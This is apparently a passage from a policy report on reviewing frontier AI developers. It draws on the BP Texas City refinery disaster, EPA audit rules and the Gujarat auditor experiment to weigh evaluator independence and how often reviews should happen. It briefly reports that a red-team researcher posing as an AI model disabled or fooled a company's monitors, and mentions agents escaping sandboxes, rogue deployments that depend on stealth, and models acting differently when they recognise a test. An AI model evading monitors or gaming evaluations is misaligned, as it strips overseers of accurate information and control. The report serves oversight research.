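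BP had reduced personal injuries, but the panel concluded that it "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence of acceptable process safety (quoted by Izundu in the *Oil & Gas Journal*). A death counted in the company's injury rate the same as any other recordable injury. BP's safety campaigns and rewards concentrated on personal safety, so managers had more reason to prevent falls than to replace a blowdown stack.

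The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that cost-cutting and pressure to produce damaged process safety at the refinery. BP set a target of cutting costs by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, while much of the refinery was in disrepair. The central training department shrank from 28 people to 8, and operators had no simulator for practicing difficult startups. BP also ignored a staffing study that recommended an extra control-room operator whenever the unit started up. The Board cannot say that a larger budget would have prevented the explosion, but several of the missing safeguards would clearly have cost money.

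BP's safety reports also lost important information as they moved up the company. BP's policy required each refinery's manager to send the group chief executive an annual safety report. In practice, staff combined the refineries' reports into one, and other managers then combined that with reports from the rest of the division. The combined versions left out serious safety failures. No member of BP's board was responsible for checking the programs meant to prevent major accidents.

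### OSHA's inspections and the British safety case

OSHA had inspected the refinery several times in the years before the explosion, mainly after deaths, but had not recognized the danger of a catastrophe. Nationally, it concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates. A refinery with few injuries but badly maintained equipment could therefore look like a low priority to OSHA for the same reason it looked safe to BP. OSHA did very few comprehensive process safety inspections, and only a limited number of its inspectors were trained to do them.

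After the explosion, OSHA found 301 willful violations and fined BP $21 million, the largest fine it had ever issued but only about 1.4% of the $1.5 billion in losses. OSHA still did not comprehensively inspect the refinery's other units, although another two serious accidents occurred there within five months. The settlement instead required BP to hire an expert to audit the site's process safety.

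Britain also requires the operator of a particularly hazardous site to argue in writing that the site is safe. In this document, called a safety case, the operator identifies how a major accident could happen and explains why its precautions are sufficient. The regulator then examines the argument. An American company, by contrast, can defend itself by showing that it carried out the activities in OSHA's rule. Britain adopted safety cases for offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and it requires similar reports from the most hazardous sites on land.

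Anthropic's risk reports resemble safety cases, because the company argues that its risk is low and METR examines the argument. Both have a similar weakness, which is that the company knows which conclusion it needs. The reviewer must therefore have enough expertise and access to notice what the argument leaves out. British oversight did not prevent the three incidents at Grangemouth.

### Leading and lagging indicators

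The Baker panel recommended that BP develop both lagging and leading indicators for process safety. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as injuries, fires or leaks, while leading indicators measure the condition of the safeguards, such as the share of alarms that pass their tests.

In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, published a four-tier scheme for process safety indicators. The top tiers are mostly lagging indicators and the bottom tiers mostly leading ones. Events at Texas City illustrate each tier.

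| Tier | What it counts | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with serious consequences | The explosion |
| 2 | Smaller releases | Perhaps some of the eight earlier releases from the stack, depending on their size |
| 3 | Events that test the safeguards, such as a level above its safe limit | High liquid levels in the tower during most earlier startups |
| 4 | How well people carry out the safety program | Overdue safety actions |

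A company has far more events to count in the lower tiers, so it can notice a change sooner. At Texas City, 15% of open hazard-analysis recommendations were overdue in 2001, and 20% of open safety actions were overdue in 2004. The figures cover different lists, so the rise may not be real, but an executive would have learned more about the danger of an explosion from either one than from the injury rate.

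Leading indicators are also easier to manipulate. Staff at Texas City checked off safety requirements that nobody had met. If a manager's bonus depends on having few overdue actions, the easiest way to earn it is to mark them as complete or move the deadlines. An auditor can limit this by inspecting the equipment for a sample of the actions marked complete. The scheme's lower tiers are meant mainly for a company's internal use, so outsiders usually see the figures that are slowest to reflect a change in safety.

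### Evidence that the rule prevents accidents

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule, first issued in 1996, to protect people who live near hazardous sites. For most chemical plants and refineries, its prevention requirements have been essentially the same as OSHA's. Sites must report serious accidents to EPA, and these reports provide some evidence on how the two rules have worked.

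*Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (EPA, 2026) counts 147 reportable accidents among 12,396 registered sites in 2014 and 81 among 11,510 in 2023. The yearly rate fell from about 1.2% of sites to 0.7%. This drop is too large to be chance, but it is weak evidence for the rule because both rules were already about twenty years old in 2014 and there is no comparison group of similar plants exempt from them. Better technology could explain part of the fall. Some sites may also have failed to report accidents, since EPA is considering special audits for those it catches doing so.

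The agency had similar trouble with a narrower requirement that companies look for safer chemicals and designs. In 2019 it found that places with such rules had no fewer accidents than the rest of the country, and it dropped the federal version. By 2022 it had decided that the comparison could not show whether the rules worked, because New Jersey, a state with such a rule, had at most two accidents a year in the relevant industries. With so few accidents, even a very effective rule would be hard to distinguish from a useless one. The studies of bank supervision and hospital surveys are considerably stronger evidence that inspection can change outcomes.

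Serious accidents also continue. *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* counts more than 2,800 reported incidents and 113 deaths at regulated sites since 2004. It comes from Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes weakening EPA's rule. These totals don't measure how much harm the rule prevented.

The record on the investigators' recommendations is better. AIHA's *On 20th Anniversary of Fatal Refinery Disaster, CSB Reflects on Lessons Learned* (2025) reports that the Board had successfully closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from Texas City. But in 2022 a fire killed two workers in Toledo, Ohio, at another of the five refineries that the Baker panel had criticized. The Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) notes that its report on the Toledo fire referred back to Texas City.

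### Outside audits after an accident

EPA has repeatedly changed its position on whether a company can audit itself after an accident. A 2017 rule required an independent audit after a single reportable accident. EPA dropped the requirement in 2019 and restored it in 2024, though companies do not have to comply with the 2024 rule until May 10, 2027. That rule also lets regulators order an audit when conditions at a site could lead to an accident.

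EPA announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule (EPA's *Risk Management Program Safer Communities by Chemical Accident Prevention Final Rule*), and in February 2026 it proposed two alternatives. The first would abolish the requirement for outside audits. The second would require one only after two accidents within five years, collect data on the results, and end the program after ten years. Both would remove regulators' power to order an audit because of dangerous conditions.

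The agency argues that it has no figures comparing outside audits with self-audits, that qualified auditors may be scarce, and that a poor audit could distract a company from real dangers. It also says it cannot predict which sites will have a second accident, and notes that 65% of the sites that had an accident between 2004 and 2013 had no other within ten years.

That last figure supports outside audits better than EPA suggests, because it means 35% of sites with one accident had another. About 6% of all regulated sites had any reportable accident between 2014 and 2023. A site with one accident was therefore more than five times as likely to have another in ten years as a typical site was to have any. Some of this difference probably reflects site size and the chemicals involved, but an accident is still a sensible reason to look more closely at a site.

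The audits also cost relatively little. EPA estimates that abolishing them would save companies about $7.5 million a year in total. The Texas City explosion cost more than $1.5 billion, so the audits would pay for themselves if they prevented one such accident every 200 years, not counting the cost of repairs.

It is hard to show that outside audits would prevent an accident. BP's own auditors had found many of the problems at Texas City, and the company might also have failed to act on an outsider's report. The 2024 rule addresses this by requiring companies to send their response to the audit, with a schedule for repairs, to a committee of the board of directors. EPA would remove this requirement even if it kept the audits, because it has no data showing that informing the board improves compliance. At BP, however, reports no longer mentioned serious failures by the time they reached the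 top of the company. EPA would also drop a two-year ban on auditors taking a job with a company they have audited, because it fears the ban could discourage the few available experts from doing audits.

In an August summary, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year. In late September, Earthjustice still described the changes as a proposal. Unless EPA finishes the new rule or postpones the deadline, companies will have to hire outside auditors after a single accident, starting in May 2027.

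## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

A chemical company that needs an outside audit after an accident hires the auditor itself, and AI developers will do the same under the Illinois act. The auditor then has an incentive to please the client, who decides whether to rehire it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment that tested a way to remove this incentive, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

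### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat began requiring plants that could pollute heavily to have a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee.

The system had strict safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify it every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could bar auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

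Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit cost around 40,000 rupees to carry out at a textile plant, and most of the plants made textiles. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

### The reformed system

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

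- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, arrived unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

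Repeating a fifth of the readings is enough to make cheating risky. If the checks are independent, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8^10).

### False reports and pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found 19% in that range. If the plants had been aiming just below the limit, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

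Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements showed. The reform cut this gap by about 80%. It did not end false reporting, since auditors still recorded too many readings just under the limit.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the reformed system. Better firms joining the reformed system therefore cannot explain the improvement.

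About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less than plants under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

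The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. More accurate audits of AI companies might likewise change little if nobody acts on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if its findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

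### Why no single part gets the credit

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can look for a lenient one. If someone else chooses but the fee is too low, the auditor cannot afford to take the measurements. If no one repeats the measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or accept a bribe from the plant.

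There is some evidence about individual parts of the reform. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. Every reformed plant got accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. Auditors had reported higher pollution at the reformed plants in the first year, before accuracy pay began, so the reform had some effect without it. The evidence on repeat measurements is more tentative. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their plants had recently had a surprise visit.

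The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues note that the effects could fade, for example if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

### METR's independence from Anthropic

Gyges considers METR's social ties to Anthropic the most serious reason it cannot be a meaningful check on the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Curi (2026) reports a related criticism in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that some evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

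The other objections concern staffing and payment. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny, data analysis used most of the tokens in METR's recent work at Anthropic. Gyges does not suspect METR of reselling tokens but points out that they are the companies' main product and may be worth millions of dollars.

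Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND Corporation program funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits having no proof.

METR's disclosures describe a more direct form of influence. METR (2026) states that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text. Being able to edit a report lets a company influence it without paying for it. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

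Seven weeks after Gyges's essay appeared, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which counts against the essay's conclusion. Auditors under Gujarat's old system seldom reported such unwelcome findings. But one critical review cannot show whether METR softened others, and Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from repeating much of METR's work.

Gyges ranks Anthropic's power to remove METR as the least important objection. The Gujarat results suggest that it should rank higher, because the same audit firms reported more truthfully when plants could no longer choose them and someone checked their work. Personal ties may still matter, since random assignment also sent auditors to plants whose managers they may not have known. Random assignment would do less to separate people in AI safety, where many evaluators and company staff already know each other.

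METR's funding is still better protected than that of Gujarat's old auditors, whose income came from the plants they audited. The Illinois act is closer to the old Gujarat system, because even an auditor whose fee cannot depend on the result may want next year's contract.

### Access, other business and minimum conditions

Much of the debate about evaluators in September 2026 concerned access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure evaluations produce useful results now that important AI companies have promised to let evaluators in. Gujarat illustrates the difference between access and evidence. Auditors could enter every plant three times a year with the right equipment to measure its pollution, but they had little reason to report what they found, and many of their readings were false.

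More than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on September 18. It sets five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control.
- Each developer admits several evaluation organizations with different expertise and lets them report disagreements.
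- Evaluators can disclose their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter.
- Companies cannot retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on their funding continuing.
- Evaluators get access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees.

Several signatories work for evaluation organizations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they have an interest in the demand for evaluators. The five conditions are still sensible. The funding condition is particularly important because it makes evaluators less afraid of losing income, which a ban on result-dependent fees does not do. But a developer could meet all five conditions and still choose its own evaluators.

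Having several evaluators also provides a weaker check if no two of them examine the same question, because they can't compare their answers. OpenAI has four assessors but has agreed on specific questions with each of them, so their work may not overlap.

Under the letter's independence condition, evaluators should also have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers. This is a problem for a consultancy such as Accenture, which is evaluating Anthropic and does other business with AI developers. Suppose a consultancy earns $2 million from evaluating a developer and $100 million from helping clients install that developer's models. A harsh report could put the larger sum at risk even if the evaluation fee is guaranteed. The letter does not define "significant", but the $100 million of other work would surely count.

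A large consultancy can also offer staff and experience with corporate controls that a small nonprofit lacks, and it may not depend on any single developer for much of its income. The Gujarat experiment provides no evidence on this trade-off because it did not examine auditors who sold other services to the plants. Hospital accreditors that sell advice are a closer comparison, as are American financial auditors, who face legal limits on selling other services to the companies they audit.

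### Remedies and the evidence for them

| Remedy | Evidence from Gujarat |
|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | Supported as part of the package |
| Pooled funding at a fixed fee | Supported as part of the package |
| Repeat measurements by a second team | Supported as part of the package, with tentative evidence of a separate effect |
| Pay for accuracy | Supported as part of the package, with better but nonrandom evidence of a separate effect |
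| Certification and limits on consecutive years | Both existed under the old system, which still produced false reports |
| A permanent body that audits the auditors | None |
| Cooling-off periods | None |
| State examiners | None |

The case for the last three remedies relies on analogy with accounting, banking and other industries. Applying the remedies that the experiment supports to AI companies also requires an analogy, because the experiment involved factories whose pollution was measurable and subject to legal limits.

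Repeat measurements are the hardest part of the Gujarat experiment to apply to AI companies. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, add that the tests come from the same competitive environment as the models. Two teams that use the same flawed benchmark could get the same wrong result.

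Some facts about a company are much easier for a second team to check. If an evaluator reported that Birch's monitor reads 90% of its agents' logs, a second team could count the logs and find that it reads only 20%. Even then, paying evaluators for accuracy would be harder than in Gujarat, because a handful of companies would provide far fewer comparisons than hundreds of plants with several pollutants each.

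Pooled funding is simpler. Developers could pay a levy, as they will for New York's new AI office, and a separate body could use it to pay the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators and support their independence. METR also avoids fees from developers by relying on donors, but Gyges points out that donors can have interests of their own.

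If the same body also assigned the evaluators, a developer could no longer shop for a lenient one. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer organizations can assess a frontier developer, so the body would sometimes have little choice of whom to assign. A new team would also need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. Longer assignments seem right for AI companies, provided the developer cannot end them early.

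Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the firms that audit American public companies. Gujarat's regulator could already disqualify auditors, but it considered their reports too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. A similar body for AI would therefore need to repeat some of the auditors' work itself or pay others to do so.

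Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. These could discourage evaluators from going easy on a future employer. But they would also shrink an already small pool of experts, and there is little direct evidence of how much leniency they prevent. Requiring evaluators to disclose recent and planned moves would be less restrictive, but evaluators would still be tempted to go easy on a future employer.

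State examiners do not depend on the company for their jobs or their access. The studies of banks are fairly good evidence that examiners reduce risk. But examiners can grow too close to the companies they supervise, and Gujarat's High Court turned to private auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing. A government without enough AI experts to conduct whole assessments could start with a smaller job, such as choosing the private evaluators and repeating a random sample of their checks.

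## How the review regimes compare and how often an AI company should be reviewed

Banks, hospitals and chemical plants work under older and better-tested review rules than AI companies do.

| | Banks | Hospitals | Chemical plants | METR's four-company pilot | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 12 months, or 18 for small, sound banks | At most 36 months | Compliance audit every 3 years; hazard analysis every 5 | One month-long window, with a repeat tentatively planned | Ongoing at Anthropic; a limited first phase at OpenAI |
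| Event triggers | Trouble or new owners end the 18-month exception | Complaints | Process changes, near misses, accidents | None | None required |
| Surprise visits | Examiners follow the largest banks all year | Yes | Not for self-audits | No | None promised, but METR has ongoing access at Anthropic |
| Depth of access | Internal records and managers | Records, staff and the care of sampled patients | All relevant information, including trade secrets | Best internal models, plus what each company shared | Employee-like at Anthropic; agreed questions at OpenAI |
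| Public results | Ratings are confidential | Accreditation status | Audit reports can stay inside the company | One joint report, with redactions | Published reports, with redactions |
| Power to compel change | Formal demands, fines, loss of deposit insurance | Loss of accreditation and Medicare payments | Fines; duty to correct deficiencies | None | None |

The older regimes can force an organization to change, but the public learns little about what reviewers found. The public learns much more from the AI assessments, but these can't force changes. An AI regulator could probably force changes and also publish its findings. Bank ratings are secret partly because a bad one might cause a run, which isn't a risk for an AI company because it has no depositors. An AI company does have trade secrets, which justify removing particular details but not withholding the conclusions.

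The older regimes set a maximum time between reviews, and an event can bring the next review forward. No similar rule binds the AI companies. OpenAI let investigators in after the July attack, but it did so voluntarily and limited what they could examine.

Reviewers had already found much of what was wrong at Silicon Valley Bank and Texas City, but nobody made the organizations fix it in time. More frequent visits would not have solved that central problem. The interval between visits matters most when an organization changes a lot in that time, and AI companies change unusually fast.

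### How much changes between reviews

Suppose a measured capability doubles every d months and reviewers come every T months. Just before the next review, the capability has reached

2^(T/d)

times the level that the reviewers last saw.

The best-known doubling time is for METR's "time horizon", which is explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the experts needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long the agent can work unattended.

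METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 130.8 days since 2023, or every 196.5 days over the full record since 2019. The faster figure still looks reasonable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot. It reports that METR's November update, which used much longer tasks, found some capabilities still growing exponentially.

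| Time between reviews | Growth if the horizon doubles every 131 days | Growth if it doubles every 197 days |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| One year | 6.9 times | 3.6 times |
| Three years | About 330 times | About 48 times |

At the faster rate, a company whose agents had a 16-hour horizon (two working days) at one yearly review would have agents with a horizon of about 110 hours (nearly three working weeks) by the next. The bottom row is not a forecast, because nobody knows whether the trend will last three years. But even at the slower rate, the three-year cycle used for hospitals looks far too long for AI companies.

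The assets of Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew by about 73% a year at their fastest. At the faster doubling time, an AI company's time horizon grows that much in about 104 days. Assets and time horizons are very different, so the comparison shows only how quickly an AI company can outgrow a timetable designed for banks.

An error that inflates every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the calculation, because it cancels out of the ratio. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error in the doubling time, in either direction, would put the yearly figure between 5.8 and 8.6.

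The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest human experts. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than estimated.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such charts greatly overstate what agents can do in real research work. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that the task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because the horizon in OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks predicted. A constant gap would cancel out here too, but if the gap keeps widening, a review of a company's everyday research agents will stay current for longer than the table suggests.

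Evidence from Anthropic suggests the opposite. If growth in Anthropic's time horizon sped up by the same factor of 1.9 as the company's benchmark index, the horizon would double about every 69 days and grow roughly fortyfold in a year. However, the index is a different measure, and the speed-up was smaller when METR included all developers. A reviewer should therefore set the review interval using the company's own recent results, and shorten it if those results start to rise faster.

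### What the formula leaves out

A sevenfold rise in capability need not raise risk sevenfold. The formula measures only part of what agents have the means to do, and leaves out motive and opportunity. For example, Birch, the hypothetical company whose monitor covers a fifth of its agents' logs, could miss far fewer incidents by connecting its remaining tools to the monitor, without any change in the time horizon.

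Even the agents' means may not grow at the measured rate. The time horizon is measured mostly on tasks that a computer can score, but running a rogue deployment also takes judgment and stealth. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A company's agents could therefore improve rapidly at programming while remaining poor at hiding from an investigation.

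But risk can also rise faster than capability, as in the earlier example of an agent that has to stay hidden for fifty steps. At a company with weak monitoring, a small improvement on a benchmark could mean a large increase in risk.

The measurement can also fail just when reviewers need it. METR warned in May that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports in the November update that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A flat score is a poor reason to postpone a review, because it may only mean that agents can already do nearly all the test's tasks.

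### The delay before publication

METR's first assessment window closed on March 16, 2026, and its report appeared 64 days later. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows by about 40% in 64 days. The review of Anthropic's models as of July 15 took 113 days to appear, during which the time horizon would grow by about 80%.

Readers rely on the latest published review until the next one appears. If each report comes out L months after its cutoff date, the oldest information they have to rely on is T + L months old, and the growth since then is

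2^((T + L)/d)

With yearly reviews, this is 9.7 times with a 64-day delay and 6.9 times without it. With three-monthly reviews, it is 2.3 times with the delay and 1.6 times without it. A 113-day delay would be longer than the three-month interval, so the next cutoff would pass about three weeks before the previous report came out.

Cutting a day from the time spent writing, checking and redacting a report helps readers as much as cutting a day from the interval between reviews, and it doesn't require reviewers to repeat any work. They could publish their main conclusions within a couple of weeks and the supporting evidence later. Haste could lead to mistakes, and readers would briefly have to accept conclusions they couldn't check, but the current delays leave them with nothing for months. Delay mainly harms outsiders, because the company can start fixing problems as soon as reviewers tell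 it what they have found.

The length of a review limits how often a company can practically be reviewed. If a regulator wanted the time horizon never to exceed twice what the latest published review described, the interval between reviews and the delay could total at most 131 days. With a 64-day delay, reviews would have to come every 67 days. METR's team spent 78 days at Anthropic on one main question, so reviews of that length would overlap.

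Staffing is another limit. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees for those eleven weeks. Doing the same work every three months at four companies would occupy eight or nine people all year, about a quarter of METR's staff, and would still cover only the speed of research.

Money is less of a problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a review lasting several months and based mainly on direct evidence would cost $1 million or more. Four a year would cost at least $4 million, or 0.8% of annual revenue for the smallest company that California counts as large.

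### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous monitoring

A company can have some parts reviewed less often than others. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a "living assessment", in which reviewers examine each part as often as it tends to change.

Governance, safety culture, security and incident response usually change slowly, so reviewers would examine them in depth once or twice a year. Training runs, releases and incidents would trigger separate reviews of whether the company had applied its safeguards and made reasonable decisions. Automated monitoring would track what changes fastest, such as software settings and the behavior of deployed models. A lead auditor would combine the results.

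The assessor would also state the conditions each conclusion depends on. For example, the assessor might conclude that monitoring at Alder, Birch's more careful counterpart, is adequate as long as the monitor reads every log, the agents write only to the scratch area, and the company keeps using the same model. If Alder's engineers connected an unmonitored tool in May, the first condition would fail. The conclusion would then be suspended or downgraded until someone reviewed the change, even if the next scheduled visit was in November. Without such conditions, Alder could keep citing a favorable report that was no longer accurate.

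Brundage and colleagues cite precedents from information security and aviation, where an organization can lose its certification or have to amend it if conditions change. They admit that AI is a harder case because developers update their systems more often, the effects can be subtle, and there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new review. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates. They expect full continuous monitoring only at their third level of assurance, which they thought might be feasible in early 2027 if investment began soon.

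Fixed review dates have some advantages over more responsive methods. Everyone can see when a review is late, and a company can't avoid a review by deciding that nothing important has happened. A scheduled review can also catch gradual change. If a company makes twenty small changes to its agents' permissions, and each raises the number of missed incidents by 5%, the total rises about 2.7-fold (1.05^20). Each change might be too small to trigger a review on its own. But a fixed date gives staff time to prepare, and serious events can happen between reviews, as the July attack did between METR's rounds.

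Triggers bring in reviewers when something has changed, but only if somebody recognizes the event and reports it. OpenAI's staff knew about the June 27 alarm and let the run continue. If they had also decided whether it justified an outside review, there probably wouldn't have been one. A trigger should depend on a fact that leaves little room for judgment, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox that was supposed to prevent it. Triggers also shouldn't depend on public release, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the attack.

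Continuous monitoring is the fastest of the three regimes, but it covers only what the company has connected to it. At OpenAI, the cybersecurity evaluations were not connected. METR reports that its researcher at Anthropic, playing the part of an AI model, disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have detected the attack almost immediately.

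An outside reviewer can look for gaps in coverage by comparing records from different sources. If the computing cluster at Birch started 10,000 agent sessions on Tuesday and the monitor read logs from 2,000, the reviewer knows that the monitor missed 8,000 without reading any of them. This check would take little enough work to run every day. It would miss agents running on computers outside the cluster, so somebody would still need to visit and ask what other machines the company uses.

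A sensible timetable would combine these methods. Reviewers would assess the whole company at least once a year, and preferably every six months while capabilities grow this quickly. They would repeat the most important capability and monitoring tests every three months, and check the monitors' coverage continuously. A serious incident, a much more capable internal model or a major increase in agents' permissions would trigger an early review. The doubling time supports testing every three months fairly well. The case for reviewing governance every six months instead of every year is weaker, and depends on how often a company reorganizes its staff and changes its rules.

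### What older industries have and AI lacks

None of the research on banks, hospitals and chemical plants isolates the effect of the time between reviews. The studies compare more inspection with less, one kind of inspector with another, or the week when surveyors are in the building with the weeks before and after. The timetables in these older regimes are therefore evidence of what regulators and companies could manage, not of how often a review should happen.

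Those industries also have long records of past failures to learn from. Many banks have failed, so examiners can learn what a dangerous balance sheet looks like. Hospital researchers could detect a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points because they had data on 1.7 million admissions. AI companies have minor incidents to study but no catastrophic loss of control.

The lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety when there are so few companies. Suppose ten developers operate for five years without a catastrophe. Even if each had a 5.8% risk per year, all ten would avoid one about one time in twenty (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). Regulators therefore could not reliably tell from this record whether the industry was extremely safe or had an alarming level of risk. Chemical plant regulators have a milder form of this problem even though they oversee more than 11,000 sites.

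The small number of AI companies also makes it hard to test how well the reviews work. Gujarat's experiment had hundreds of plants, but in an experiment with ten AI companies, a single badly run developer could determine the result. Researchers could instead assign different kinds of review to teams or projects within a company, which would provide more comparisons. But the teams share managers and security systems, so a warning to one could change how the others behave.

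The AI measures are also less settled. Two laboratories measuring the same chimney gas can expect similar results, but two AI evaluators can agree on a score and both be wrong about how the model acts in ordinary use, because it may behave differently when it recognizes a test (evaluation awareness). Hospital staff also behave differently during inspections, but researchers can estimate the effect by comparing deaths in inspection weeks with deaths in other weeks.

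The comparison is much stronger for ordinary organizational failures, because people at AI companies can make the same mistakes as people at banks and refineries. A reviewer can check, without a theory of AI motives, whether an alarm reached the right manager or a repair is six months overdue.

### Reviewing a company before standards exist

In the September essay, Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Verification requires a claim that evidence could clearly confirm or refute, and an audit requires a standard to compare the company against. Research on loss of control is too young to provide either in most cases. Developers report scores on tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. No company has published a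 set of claims that covers all the important questions about loss of control.

Cotra wants every developer in every country to eventually be held to shared standards. But she thinks people first need to know how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well those measures work. She therefore wants outside investigators to work like scientists, proposing explanations and looking for new ways to test them. In the meantime, she thinks companies should manage their own safety and slow down where necessary, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported doing with some of their training.

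The argument is persuasive when applied to certificates that declare a company safe. If assessors can't agree on how to measure a model's willingness to undermine human control, a certificate may mostly reflect how well the company wrote its documents. Brundage and colleagues, who are more optimistic about audits, also acknowledge that no detailed set of criteria is generally accepted. They want auditors to choose their own methods and widen an inquiry when they find something unexpected, which would allow the kind of investigation Cotra wants.

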